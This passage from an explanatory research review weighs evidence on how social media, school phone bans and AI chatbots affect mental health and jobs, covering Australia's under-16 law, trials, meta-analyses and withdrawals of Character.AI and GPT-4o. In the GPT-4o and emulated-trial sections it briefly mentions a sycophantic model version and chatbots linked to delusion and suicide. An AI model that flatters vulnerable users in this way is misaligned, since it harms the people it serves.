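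The Danish results are the hardest to reconcile with the American payroll data. They cover only the first two years after ChatGPT's launch, but the payroll gap was already large by then. Measuring whole workplaces could hide a loss of junior jobs. If young staff work a tenth of a workplace's hours and their hours fall by 13%, the total falls by 1.3%, which is less than the 2% fall that the study can't rule out. However, an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also reports no effect in early-career jobs or among the heaviest users.

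Most Danish employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives, and workers had taken on new tasks such as checking AI output, so low adoption doesn't explain the Danish result. If chatbots alone had caused the American gap, some sign of it should have appeared among young Danes. Its absence suggests that part of the gap comes from something more specific to the United States, such as its slowdown in hiring.

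## What happens to the harm when the product is withdrawn?

Drug-safety reviewers ask whether a patient's symptoms faded after the patient stopped taking the drug. Researchers can ask the same question about a whole population when a government bans a product, a company withdraws it, or an outage takes it offline. These events can be natural experiments because users lose the product whether or not they want to. People who quit by choice are harder to learn from, since a teenager may delete Instagram because she is feeling better or because she is feeling worse.

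Governments tend to ban a product when the harm looks alarming, and a harm at an unusual peak often falls back by itself. A study of a ban therefore needs a comparison group, just as a study of a launch does.

A withdrawal study also needs evidence that exposure fell. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that visits to pornography websites dropped by 30% to 50% after the UK required age checks. But subscriptions to VPNs, which route a person's traffic through another country, also rose, in some cases by more than 1,000%. A British visitor using a VPN appears to be abroad, so the true drop in visits was probably smaller.

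### Australia's restrictions on under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but children face no penalty. The law covers accounts rather than use. Even if it worked perfectly, a 14-year-old could still watch YouTube without logging in, as Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) point out in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids*.

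Three teams surveyed young Australians about three or four months after the law took effect. *Early days, early insights* (2026), produced by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, with advice from Stanford University's Social Media Lab, compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before and after. Barnes and colleagues recruited 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 and followed up 408 of them. In *Why Bans Fail* (2026), Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues surveyed 507 teenagers once and used those aged 16 to 18 as the comparison group.

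| Study | Ages | Measure | Without the restrictions | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSafety | 10–15 | Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% (before) | 42.1% |
| eSafety | 10–15 | Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% (before) | 81.5% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 12–13 | Used social media every day | 51% (before) | 49% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 14–15 | Used social media every day | 78% (before) | 69% |
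| Bursztyn and colleagues | 14–15 | Used a restricted platform in the past week | 87.1% (ages 16–18) | 63.8% |

In the study by Barnes and colleagues, more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms at follow-up, most of them through their own accounts. eSafety found that 13% of children had an account before the law but not afterwards, and most of these children kept using the platforms without one. Only about 3% of all the children had an account before the law and used no restricted platform afterwards. Half of those who still had an account said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

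Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that about 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying, because 63.8% is 27% lower than 87.1%. That assumes they would otherwise have used the platforms as much as older Australians do. If American 14- and 15-year-olds are the comparison, of whom 97.5% used the platforms, the estimate rises to 35%. Neither figure lasted: the revised version, *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (2026), reports that compliance had dropped to about 5% two months later. (Leonardo Bursztyn founded a company that develops digital wellness tools, and Angela Duckworth advises it. Both disclose this.)

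#### Comparing teenagers on either side of 16

Barnes and colleagues tried to isolate the law's effect with a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just above and below a cut-off. A teenager aged 15 years and 11 months is much like one aged 16 years and 1 month, except that the law covers only the younger one. A sudden gap in social media use at 16 would therefore suggest the law had an effect.

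The estimated gap in daily use was 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −92 to +83, which is too wide to rule out a large difference in either direction. The analysis could include only the 87 participants who were close enough to their sixteenth birthday, and the researchers had planned the study to detect a gap of 45 points. Some of those who had just turned 16 had also spent most of the previous three months under the restrictions, so the two groups differed less in exposure than their ages suggest.

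In the same data, daily use fell by 9 points among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose by 9 points among those aged 16 and over, which gives a difference-in-differences estimate that the law reduced daily use by 18 points. The older group had only about 100 people, so chance could move that estimate by roughly 13 points in either direction. The estimate also assumes that without the law, daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds would have risen from 78% to 87% within months, which is hard to believe. The law probably reduced daily use a little in this age group, but these data can't show by how much.

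#### What a flat trend in mental health means

eSafety found no change in children's wellbeing, self-esteem, psychological distress or sleep. That may look like evidence that social media was never harming them, but so few children stopped using it that the survey could not have detected much benefit.

Suppose a child who stops using these platforms improves by 0.3 standard deviations (SD), which would be a large effect. Use fell by 4.4 percentage points, so the average improvement across all children would be 0.3 × 0.044, or about 0.013 SD. If a child's two answers are correlated at about 0.6, a survey of 803 children can reliably detect an average change of roughly 0.1 SD. Stopping would have to improve each child's score by more than 2 SD for the survey to reliably detect the change. Children who only cut down could add to the average, but overall the children reported using social media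 as often as before.

The season is also a problem, because eSafety ran its first survey in November and December, near the end of the Australian school year, and its second in March and April, during the next one. Children did more homework at the second survey, which eSafety thinks may reflect the time of year. If school also makes children more anxious, that could have hidden an improvement, and the report has no comparison group of older teenagers to reveal it.

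eSafety itself concludes that it is too early to judge whether the policy can achieve its aims, because the platforms had not yet created the conditions for change. It scheduled further surveys for mid-2026, late 2026 and late 2027. These will be a better test of social media's effects only if enforcement improves, since compliance of 5% would leave even less of a change in exposure to study.

### School phone bans

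A ban on phones at school is easier to enforce, but it covers only part of the day. Most of the stronger studies find that it helps learning a little. *Ill Communication* (Beland and Murphy, 2016) used difference-in-differences to study 91 English secondary schools, many of which had banned phones at different times. Exam results at age 16 rose by 0.06 SD after a ban. The lowest-achieving pupils gained 0.14 SD, while the highest achievers gained nothing. A similar study in Sweden (Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors, 2020) found no improvement.

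*The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) studied a large Florida school district after the state restricted phones, comparing schools where pupils had used phones heavily with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose in the first year, as teachers enforced the new rule, and test scores improved in the second.

The best evidence on learning comes from *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance* (Sungu, Choudhury and Bjerre-Nielsen, 2025), a randomised trial among about 17,000 college students in India. In the trial, collecting students' phones at the start of class raised grades by 0.086 standard deviations on average but did not significantly change students' wellbeing or their overall use of digital devices.

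The evidence on mental health is weaker and more mixed. Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English schools, 20 that restricted phones and 10 that allowed them. Pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during the school day, but their total phone use was not detectably lower, and neither group had better mental wellbeing. The study compared the schools at a single point in time, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect.

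*Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (Abrahamsson, 2024) reports a much larger benefit in Norway, where middle schools introduced bans in different years. Girls' visits to specialists for psychological symptoms fell by about 60%, and bullying fell too. Less bullying could explain some of the fall in visits, but 60% is surprisingly large for a rule that applies only during school hours. Other researchers would need to find a similar effect before anyone could rely on it heavily.

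A school phone ban removes most of the relevant exposure if phones harm learning by distracting pupils in lessons, but very little if they harm mental health through lost sleep or hours of scrolling at home. The same ban can therefore be a good test of the first harm and a poor test of the second.

### Why removal need not mirror introduction

Even a ban that everyone obeys may not return a harm to its earlier level. Suppose a product raised the share of teenagers with depression from 20% to 26%, and a third of the extra cases resolve within a year of its withdrawal. The rate would then fall only to 24%, and a researcher who took that 2-point fall as the product's full effect would miss two-thirds of it.

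*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) argues that trials asking individuals to give up social media for a few weeks test a different change from the one usually blamed for harm. The usual claim is that years of use, beginning in childhood, made teenagers worse off. A teenager who never learned to make friends in person won't learn it in a month off social media, and an eating disorder that began with Instagram can continue after the teenager quits.

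In an Australian survey of 365 children aged 10 to 15, anxiety and depression were more closely linked to the age at which children first used social media than to whether they had an account, according to The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health*. This link doesn't establish that starting young does lasting damage, because children who start early may also have less supervision at home or more trouble at school. Barnes and colleagues suggest the law may do most for children who have not yet started using social media. If they are right, its main benefits would take years to appear.

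People also switch to substitutes when a product is withdrawn. In the eSafety survey, the share of children who used messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and online gaming also increased. Their use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. If a substitute causes the same harm, the harm may stay level even though the banned product was causing it. If the substitute is worse, the harm may rise.

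People who give up a habit may be irritable, bored or lonely for a while, so a study done too soon after a product is banned could find that the ban made them worse off. Repeated surveys help distinguish this reaction, which should fade within weeks, from the effects of losing something useful, which may last longer.

The effect also depends on how many people leave together. A teenager who quits while her friends stay loses touch with them, but if everyone quits, they have to meet or talk in some other way. Bursztyn and colleagues found that teenagers who complied with the Australian law were more bored and found it harder to keep up with friends. Other teenagers also saw them as less popular. On average, those covered by the law said that about two-thirds of their peers would have to stop before they would. Most of those who complied left while their friends stayed, so the Australian law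 has not yet shown what happens when a whole age group leaves social media.

### Taking chatbots away

Chatbots have already gone through several kinds of withdrawal, and each would suit a different study.

| Event | Who lost access | What they could switch to | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors, November 2025 | Users the company identified as under 18 | Other companion apps, general chatbots, an account with a false age | Self-harm and crisis contacts on either side of age 18 |
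| OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, August 2025 and February 2026 | Almost all users at first, later the few who still chose it | Newer ChatGPT models | Signs of delusion or distress in the same people's conversations |
| Outages, usually lasting hours | Everyone trying to use the service | Rival chatbots, search engines | Outcomes that can change within hours, such as crisis-line contacts |
| New York City and Los Angeles schools banned student use, September 2026 | Pupils, mainly at school | Phones and computers at home | Grades and test scores |

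#### Character.AI

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters, and parents have sued it over the deaths of teenagers. The company first limited minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then barred them from it on 25 November 2025. Adults kept access, so researchers could compare harm among users just under and just over 18. They would first have to check how many minors had claimed to be adults or moved to another app.

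Even a large effect on a small group would probably not show up in national statistics. If 500,000 Americans aged 15 to 19 lost access, and the chats had doubled their risk of suicide from the average for their age, the withdrawal would cut deaths among them from about 94 a year to 47. The national total for that age varies by about 45 deaths a year by chance, which would hide the drop. The effect would be much easier to see if the company linked its accounts to death records.

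#### GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, within days restored it to paying users after they protested, and finally removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Because users could switch straight away to a newer version of ChatGPT, these events are a good test of whether GPT-4o was more dangerous than its successors but a poor test of whether chatbots in general cause psychosis.

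The August change is more useful for estimating an average effect, because it reached ordinary users who had never chosen a model. By February, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI. Those people were probably unusually attached to it, so their reactions would be weak evidence about other users. They may, however, be the people a sycophantic model harms most.

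The research so far has mostly examined how people reacted to the loss. Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from the "#Keep4o" protests and found that some users relied on GPT-4o for work while others had formed a strong emotional bond with it. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users felt that their companion had become someone else and mourned it. These studies show that withdrawal can hurt users, but they can't show whether the product had been harming them before, since people may grieve for a companion whether the relationship was helpful or damaging.

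#### Outages and a national block

An outage comes without warning, and its timing usually has nothing to do with users' health. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to study financial markets and found that trading in shares fell during them. The same design would work for crisis-line contacts, which can change within the hour, but not for psychosis, since a delusion that took weeks to form is unlikely to disappear within hours.

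Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, but the block reduced use less than its length suggests. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output roughly halved in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools to get around the block. A study that treated all four weeks as time without ChatGPT would have misclassified most of that period.

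#### School bans on AI

Education Week reported in September that New York City's 2026 ban covers elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. Researchers could compare New York's middle schools with those of similar cities, or check whether the gap between the city's middle and high school pupils changes. But pupils who can't use a chatbot in class can still use one for homework, where it may do most to replace their own effort. As with phones, a school ban would therefore be a better test of AI's effects in lessons than of its effects on learning as a whole.

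Mental health would be an even worse outcome to choose, because private conversations with a chatbot happen mostly outside school. If a government blocked chatbots from talking to distressed people anywhere, the block would cover those conversations too. The psychologist Laura Vowels, interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* (2025), warns that this could push some people towards "wellness" apps with no clinical oversight, or towards overstretched health services. If suicides then rose, the chatbots might still have been harming people, but less than the alternatives did.

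## Do experiments on individuals explain population trends?

In a *randomised trial*, researchers use something like a coin toss to decide who gives up the product and who keeps using it, whereas in a ban or an outage no researcher chooses who loses it. If enough people take part, the two groups will start out similar in age, money, loneliness and everything else, including traits that nobody measured. Confounders then can't explain a later difference between the groups. Reverse causation can't either, because a participant's mood doesn't affect which group they are assigned to.

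### What random assignment leaves

People in a drug trial usually don't know whether they are taking the drug or a dummy pill, but people who give up Instagram know that they have. Many have heard that Instagram is bad for them, so they may report feeling better because they expect to. Most trials compare them with people who carry on as usual. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* (2024) points out that this comparison may not control for expectation, and the study gave its control group an alternative activity instead.

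Meta raised the same objection to its own research. Haidt and Rausch describe a 2020 experiment in which the company asked randomly chosen users to deactivate Facebook for a week. Those who did reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta called off further work, dismissing the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative" about the company. Meta had an obvious interest in dismissing them, but participants' expectations could still have inflated the result.

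Trials also depend on volunteers. In one very large trial, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. Fewer than 1% of the people they invited completed the trial, according to Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025). Random assignment allows a fair comparison among those who took part, but it can't show how the rest would have responded.

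Rare harms will almost never appear in a small, short trial. If 30 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, the expected number of cases in a four-week trial of 1,000 people is 0.02. Even if the product multiplied the risk by ten, about four out of five such trials would have no cases.

### Trials of cutting down on social media

Most of these trials are small and short. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, a 2023 review, includes a randomised trial that asked 40 Instagram users to give up the app for a week while another 40 continued. With groups of that size, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 SD or larger. To detect an effect of 0.2 SD, they would need nearly 800 people in total.

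Researchers therefore combine many trials in a *meta-analysis*, which averages their results and usually gives more weight to the more precise ones. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 trials and found an average benefit too small to distinguish from zero. *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 32 articles and found a small but clear benefit. Two later analyses, *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) and *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (2026), looked at depression separately. In the table, a positive number means people who cut down on social media ended up better off.

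| Meta-analysis | Size | Outcome | Effect in SD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 studies | Mental health and wellbeing together | 0.088 | −0.018 to 0.197 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 5,544 people | Wellbeing, including depression | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| May and colleagues | 1,491 people | Depression | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.41 |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 7,160 people | Depression | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.32 |

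After removing problematic studies, Burnell and colleagues estimate that cutting down on social media improves depression scores by 0.19 SD. With an effect of this size, a person in the middle of the control group would do better than about 57% of that group after cutting down. Haidt and Rausch consider such an effect important, while Burnell and colleagues conclude that their results only weakly support restricting social media. If expecting to feel better improved scores by 0.1 SD, expectation would account for about half of the estimate.

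The agreement between the larger meta-analyses is less reassuring than it looks, because they draw on many of the same trials.

#### Does the length of the break matter?

Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson averaged trials that should not be combined. People who stop for a day or two may be irritable and crave the apps, while those who stop for longer may recover and improve. Some of his 27 studies also did not ask anyone to cut down. In *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Thrul, Devkota and colleagues removed seven studies for that reason and split the rest by the length of the break. Breaks of less than a week worsened mental health by 0.175 SD, and breaks of more than a week improved it by 0.156 SD.

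Ferguson was certainly wrong to include trials that tested something else. The split by length is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose how long their own trials ran, and those planning one-day trials may also have chosen different participants, platforms and questions from those planning month-long ones. The comparison between short and long trials is therefore observational and open to the usual confounding, even though every trial is randomised.

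One trial in the 2023 review assigned the length of the break at random, from one week to four, but its groups had only 17 to 28 people, too few to settle whether length matters. Matthew Jané also criticises the reanalysis's statistics in *Unjustifiable Methods and How I plan to fix this*. He says it doesn't make clear which model it used for the effect of length, gives no intervals around the resulting curve, and appears not to have weighted the studies.

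Other meta-analyses disagree about whether longer trials find larger effects. Burnell and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a trial's length and its effect. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* reports larger benefits for depression in longer trials, although most of its trials lasted only one to three weeks. According to PsyPost, a meta-analysis by Laura Lemahieu and colleagues found no benefit from giving up social media completely. Haidt and Rausch reply that most of the trials in that meta-analysis lasted a week or less and measured passing moods rather than depression or anxiety.

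In the six-week trial before the election, Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 SD and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04 SD. These small benefits suggest that short trial length is not the main reason for weak results. Ferguson told Reason in June 2025 that the trial had "found no reliable evidence" that cutting down improves mental health, and that the weeks before an election reveal little about ordinary use. The small result may be partly due to people moving to other apps, since each participant gave up only one platform.

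Longer breaks from the apps probably help more than breaks of a day or two, but the difference is much less certain than it appears from the two numbers in Thrul and colleagues.

#### Who took part, and what they did

Haidt and Rausch use these trials as evidence about adolescents, but all the participants in Burnell and colleagues' analysis were adults or college students, with an average age of 23. ScienceBlog reports that a 2026 review by Lind covered all 40 randomised experiments on restricting social media, and that none included anyone under 16. The British government has since piloted three restrictions with 13- to 17-year-olds, including a limit of 15 minutes a day. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) reports what these teenagers experienced, but the study was qualitative and did not estimate the restrictions' effects.

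Many participants don't do what the researchers ask. *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a set of studies in which most young adults ignored a limit of 30 minutes a day. When people ignore the limit, the measured effect of cutting down can be smaller than the true one. If a trial compares everyone assigned to cut down with everyone else, and only half of those assigned do so, an effect of 0.2 SD would show up as 0.1. But in these studies, the people who did cut back gained no more than those who used social media as usual.

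That last comparison is not randomised, because participants decided for themselves whether to stick to the limit. Someone having a bad month might be less able to do so, which would make cutting back look better than it is. Someone who already felt social media was hurting them might try harder, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

Experiments can also miss an effect when participants substitute one activity for another. Collis and Eggers (2022), in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, followed students' devices over three quarters of an academic year and limited half of the students to 10 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. The restricted students moved to instant messaging, and their total time on devices did not fall. Their wellbeing and academic performance did not change significantly. The study is good evidence about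 the effect of limiting three apps, but weak evidence about the effect of reducing total screen time.

### Trials of chatbots

In the best-known chatbot experiment, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Compared with people assigned open-ended conversations, those assigned personal ones ended up slightly lonelier but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

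Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can compare kinds of use but can't show whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one. Its most quoted result is that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so people who were already lonely may have talked for longer. Random assignment guards against this problem only in comparisons between the groups that researchers created.

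#### Imitating a trial with survey data

When researchers can't run the trial they want, they can try to imitate it with existing data, a method called *target trial emulation*. They first write down the trial they would have run, including who could join, what each group would do, when follow-up would begin and which outcome they would measure. They then find people in the data who happened to do what each group would have done. This prevents some mistakes, such as comparing people from different starting dates.

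Random assignment is the hardest part of an experiment to imitate. Researchers usually replace it with statistical adjustment, often by giving some people more weight than others. Suppose a survey includes 100 lonely people, 40 of whom use chatbots heavily, and 100 people who are not lonely, 10 of whom do. Lonely people score 10 on a depression scale and the others score 5, however much they use chatbots.

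The heavy users average 9 and everyone else averages 7, so chatbots look harmful. If we count each lonely heavy user 2.5 times (100/40) and each other heavy user 10 times (100/10), so that they represent all 200 people, their average becomes 7.5. Doing the same for the light users and non-users also gives 7.5, so the apparent harm disappears. This method works only because the survey measured loneliness, and it can't correct for traits the survey didn't cover.

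*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to three waves of an American survey between June 2024 and January 2025. Of 19,099 adults at the start, 15% used generative AI at least several times a week. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, the change by follow-up was 0.18 points lower among these frequent users than among the others (95% interval −0.94 to 0.59), so the data are compatible with a small benefit, no effect or a small harm.

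If scores on the scale have a standard deviation (SD) of about 6 points, the top of that interval is an effect of about 0.1 SD. Taken at face value, the result rules out an average harm as large as the benefit that Burnell and colleagues found from cutting down on social media, but it doesn't rule out a harm half that size. It also suggests that something other than AI caused the higher rate of depression among daily users in the same team's 2025 survey.

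But only 3,109 of the 19,099 people, or 16%, answered the later survey. The loss only makes the estimate less precise if those who left were like those who stayed, but it could hide harm if people whom chatbots had harmed were less likely to return. Suppose frequent use makes a tenth of users worse by 10 points each and doesn't affect the rest, so the true average effect is 1 point. If 17% of the unaffected users return but only 4% of the harmed ones do, the average effect among those who return is 0.25 points, well inside the interval Perlis and colleagues report.

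People leave online surveys for many reasons unrelated to depression, so dropout this uneven is unlikely. Still, the result comes from about 3,000 people rather than 19,000, and perhaps 470 of them were frequent users. The researchers looked for groups that AI affected differently and found none, but if 1% of people were vulnerable, the sample would have included only about five of them who were frequent users.

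The study also measured how much people already used AI, whereas a real trial would start with people who had not yet begun. If chatbots make some users depressed in their first month, those users would already have been depressed at the first survey, and their scores might not have risen afterwards. "Frequent use" included work and school, so someone who drafted emails with AI counted the same as someone who confided in an AI companion. The survey ended before April 2025, when OpenAI released the most sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Perlis and colleagues say that harm to vulnerable people remains possible.

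The evidence suggests that ordinary AI use in 2024 had little effect on the average adult's depression. It provides almost no information about late-night conversations with an AI companion, or about psychosis.

### From a small shift to a third of depression

A small average effect can still matter to a population if it moves many people across a threshold. Haidt and Rausch estimate that if young adults cut down on social media for two weeks, the share with clinical depression could fall by about a third. They apply Burnell and colleagues' estimated effect on wellbeing, 0.22 SD, to the Warwick–Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale. National samples average about 51 on this scale, with a standard deviation of about 7. Researchers have treated scores below 41 as a sign of probable depression.

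The cut-off is 10 points, or 1.43 SD, below the average. If scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people score below it. If everyone's score rises by 0.22 SD, or about 1.5 points, the cut-off is 1.65 SD below the new average and 5.0% of people score below it, a fall of 35%. Haidt and Rausch also calculate the reverse, in which a return to normal use would raise the share from 5.0% to 7.7%, an increase of about half.

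The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on which estimate of the effect is used. The table applies the same method to other estimates from the trials.

| Estimate | Effect in SD | Share below 41 | Fall in that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson, all studies | 0.088 | 6.5% | 16% |
| Thrul and colleagues, breaks of more than a week | 0.156 | 5.7% | 26% |
| Burnell and colleagues, all outcomes | 0.17 | 5.5% | 28% |
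| Burnell and colleagues, wellbeing | 0.22 | 5.0% | 35% |

The margin of error around Burnell and colleagues' overall estimate alone gives a fall of between 14% and 42%. *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* also starts from 0.22, for depression, but concludes that a short worldwide reduction in use could prevent 17.5% of cases. Its method accounts for how many people use social media, which probably explains some of the gap, since people who don't use it can't cut down.

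#### Does everyone benefit equally?

The calculation adds the same 1.5 points to every person's score, but a trial's average doesn't show that everyone gained equally. Suppose instead that a quarter of people gain 0.88 SD and the rest gain nothing, which also averages 0.22 SD. If the people who gain are a random quarter, the share below the cut-off falls by about a fifth. If they are the quarter with the lowest scores, it falls by 86%. If they all started above 41, it doesn't fall at all.

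Some evidence suggests that distressed people do benefit from using less social media. Haidt and Rausch cite a trial of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25. Those who limited social media to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious than the control group. Researchers could answer the question more directly by reporting how many trial participants started below the cut-off and how many ended above it.

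The calculation also assumes that the standard deviation (SD) is the same in the trials as in the country. If the volunteers in a trial are more alike than the general population, with an SD of 5 points instead of 7, an effect of 0.22 SD is 1.1 points, not 1.5.

#### Does the effect last?

Most of the trials measured people after a few weeks at most. A lasting change in depression requires the benefit to persist for years, and it might shrink as people get used to the change or grow as they rebuild friendships and sleep better. The backward calculation also assumes that returning to social media does as much harm as leaving it did good. If part of the benefit came from the novelty of a break, or the satisfaction of having managed one, returning would end that part without doing equal harm.

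#### Does the scale identify depression?

The scale measures wellbeing, and a low score suggests depression but doesn't diagnose it. Everyone who crosses the threshold in this calculation started with a score between about 39.5 and 41. Participants answer 14 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, so a person can gain 1.5 points by answering one or two of them one step more positively, which few clinicians would call a recovery. The calculation estimates a fall in the number of people with low wellbeing scores. The number with clinical depression could fall by more or by less.

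### Why the population effect could be larger or smaller

Haidt and Rausch think that a third may be too low, because trials ask people to leave social media while their friends stay. They cite a survey in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked them to assume that most other students on their campus would leave too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would, on average, pay for it to happen. These answers show that students feel differently about leaving together than about leaving alone, but they don't measure depression, and people often misjudge how a change will affect them.

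The effect could also be larger at younger ages. Haidt and Rausch argue that puberty is a sensitive period, when repeated experiences have a lasting influence on the brain, so trials of college students may understate the harm to 12-year-olds. They cite a study that found the strongest link between social media use and poor mental health at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys, but that link is a correlation. The effect might also be larger for heavy users, since *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* found that limiting social media reduced anxiety more in trials whose participants had used it more.

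Other influences would make the population effect smaller than the trials suggest. Expectation and novelty may inflate the benefit, and so may relying on volunteers, who often already want to cut down. If a government imposed the change, as Australia's has tried to, many people would not want it and some would evade it. Nobody has measured the influences on each side well enough to say which outweighs the other, so the trials don't give a reliable estimate of the national effect.

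### Leaving alone and joining together

Critics of Haidt's view often argue that because quitting helps so little in the trials, social media can't have caused most of the rise in teenage depression. Chris Felton, a postdoctoral researcher at Baylor University, argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that this doesn't follow, because the trials test a different change from the one that happened in the 2010s.

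Part of the difference is that a few weeks off social media may not undo the effects of years of use. Felton says that to test the historical claim, researchers would have to compare 16-year-olds who had used social media for two years with those who had never used it.

Felton's most original point concerns scale. He separates the effect of a *local* change, in which one person quits, from that of a *global* change, in which everybody does. Write Y for a person's depression score:

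local effect = Y(only this person quits) − Y(nobody quits)

global effect = Y(everybody quits) − Y(nobody quits)

Suppose a girl scores 10 when she and all her friends use social media. If she alone quits, she scores 9, and if everybody quits, she scores 7. The local effect of quitting is a fall of 1 point, and the global effect is a fall of 3. A perfectly run trial that recruited one pupil from each of several hundred schools would correctly measure the local effect but not the global one.

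Felton describes several ways other people's social media use could keep harming someone who has quit. Her friends may show posts to her on their phones. If social media makes them anxious or depressed, their mood may affect hers. They may spend so much time online that she has nobody to meet. Institutions also adapt. Newspapers, for instance, may publish more bad news because it spreads better online. He compares quitting alone to being the only person to give up smoking in a crowded, badly ventilated block of flats.

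A global change does not necessarily have a larger effect than an individual one. Felton notes that mass use may also push companies to remove harmful content or create demand for apps that limit screen time, which would help everybody. A small result from individual trials is therefore weak evidence against Haidt and Rausch's answer to the historical trends question, but not evidence for it. Felton's point also weakens their scaling calculation, which applies the effect of quitting alone to a whole population and then argues that the true figure is probably higher.

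Researchers can get closer to the global effect with a *cluster-randomised trial*, which assigns whole groups, such as schools, instead of individuals. In Felton's ideal trial, researchers would encourage entire schools of children who had never used social media to stay off it. He cites a 2026 trial by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani as suggestive evidence that the effect per person is larger when groups leave together. But only about a third of the other people in those groups deactivated their accounts, so even this trial did not come close to testing what happens when everyone leaves. He thinks such trials could also be useful for studying widespread access to generative AI.

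Even a perfect cluster trial would not establish what caused a historical trend, for much the same reason that general causation doesn't establish specific causation. In Felton's example, a trial can show how much heart surgery raises the chance of survival, but not whether a particular survivor would have lived without it. He knows of no formal method for answering that kind of question about a national trend in mental health.

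Felton suggests combining different kinds of imperfect evidence, as researchers did for cigarettes and lung cancer, and checking whether other explanations for the trend fail. The studies need to have different weaknesses, so if the existing surveys can't separate cause from effect, adding more surveys with the same flaw wouldn't help. Ruling out other explanations is difficult when causes spread gradually, as both social media and economic change do, because nobody knows in advance when their effects should appear. Two causes can also strengthen each other, so ruling out one as the sole explanation doesn't show that it played no part.

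## Why do researchers still disagree about smartphones and teenage mental health?

Felton advises combining kinds of evidence that have different weaknesses, and both sides of the smartphone dispute think they have done so. They mostly agree that reported depression and anxiety rose among teenagers in many Western countries during the 2010s, but disagree about how much of the rise social media caused, and often about which question they are trying to answer.

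### The two cases

Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), much as the psychologist Jean Twenge did in 2017, that smartphones have harmed teenagers' mental health. He starts with the timing. From about 2012, smartphones made social media available to teenagers all day, and depression and self-harm rose soon afterwards. The rise was larger among girls, who spend more time on social media than boys (5.3 hours a day against 4.4 in the United States). It also happened in many countries at once. Haidt and Rausch cite PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds, in which life satisfaction fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories. They add that different kinds of evidence, from company documents to randomised trials, all point towards harm.

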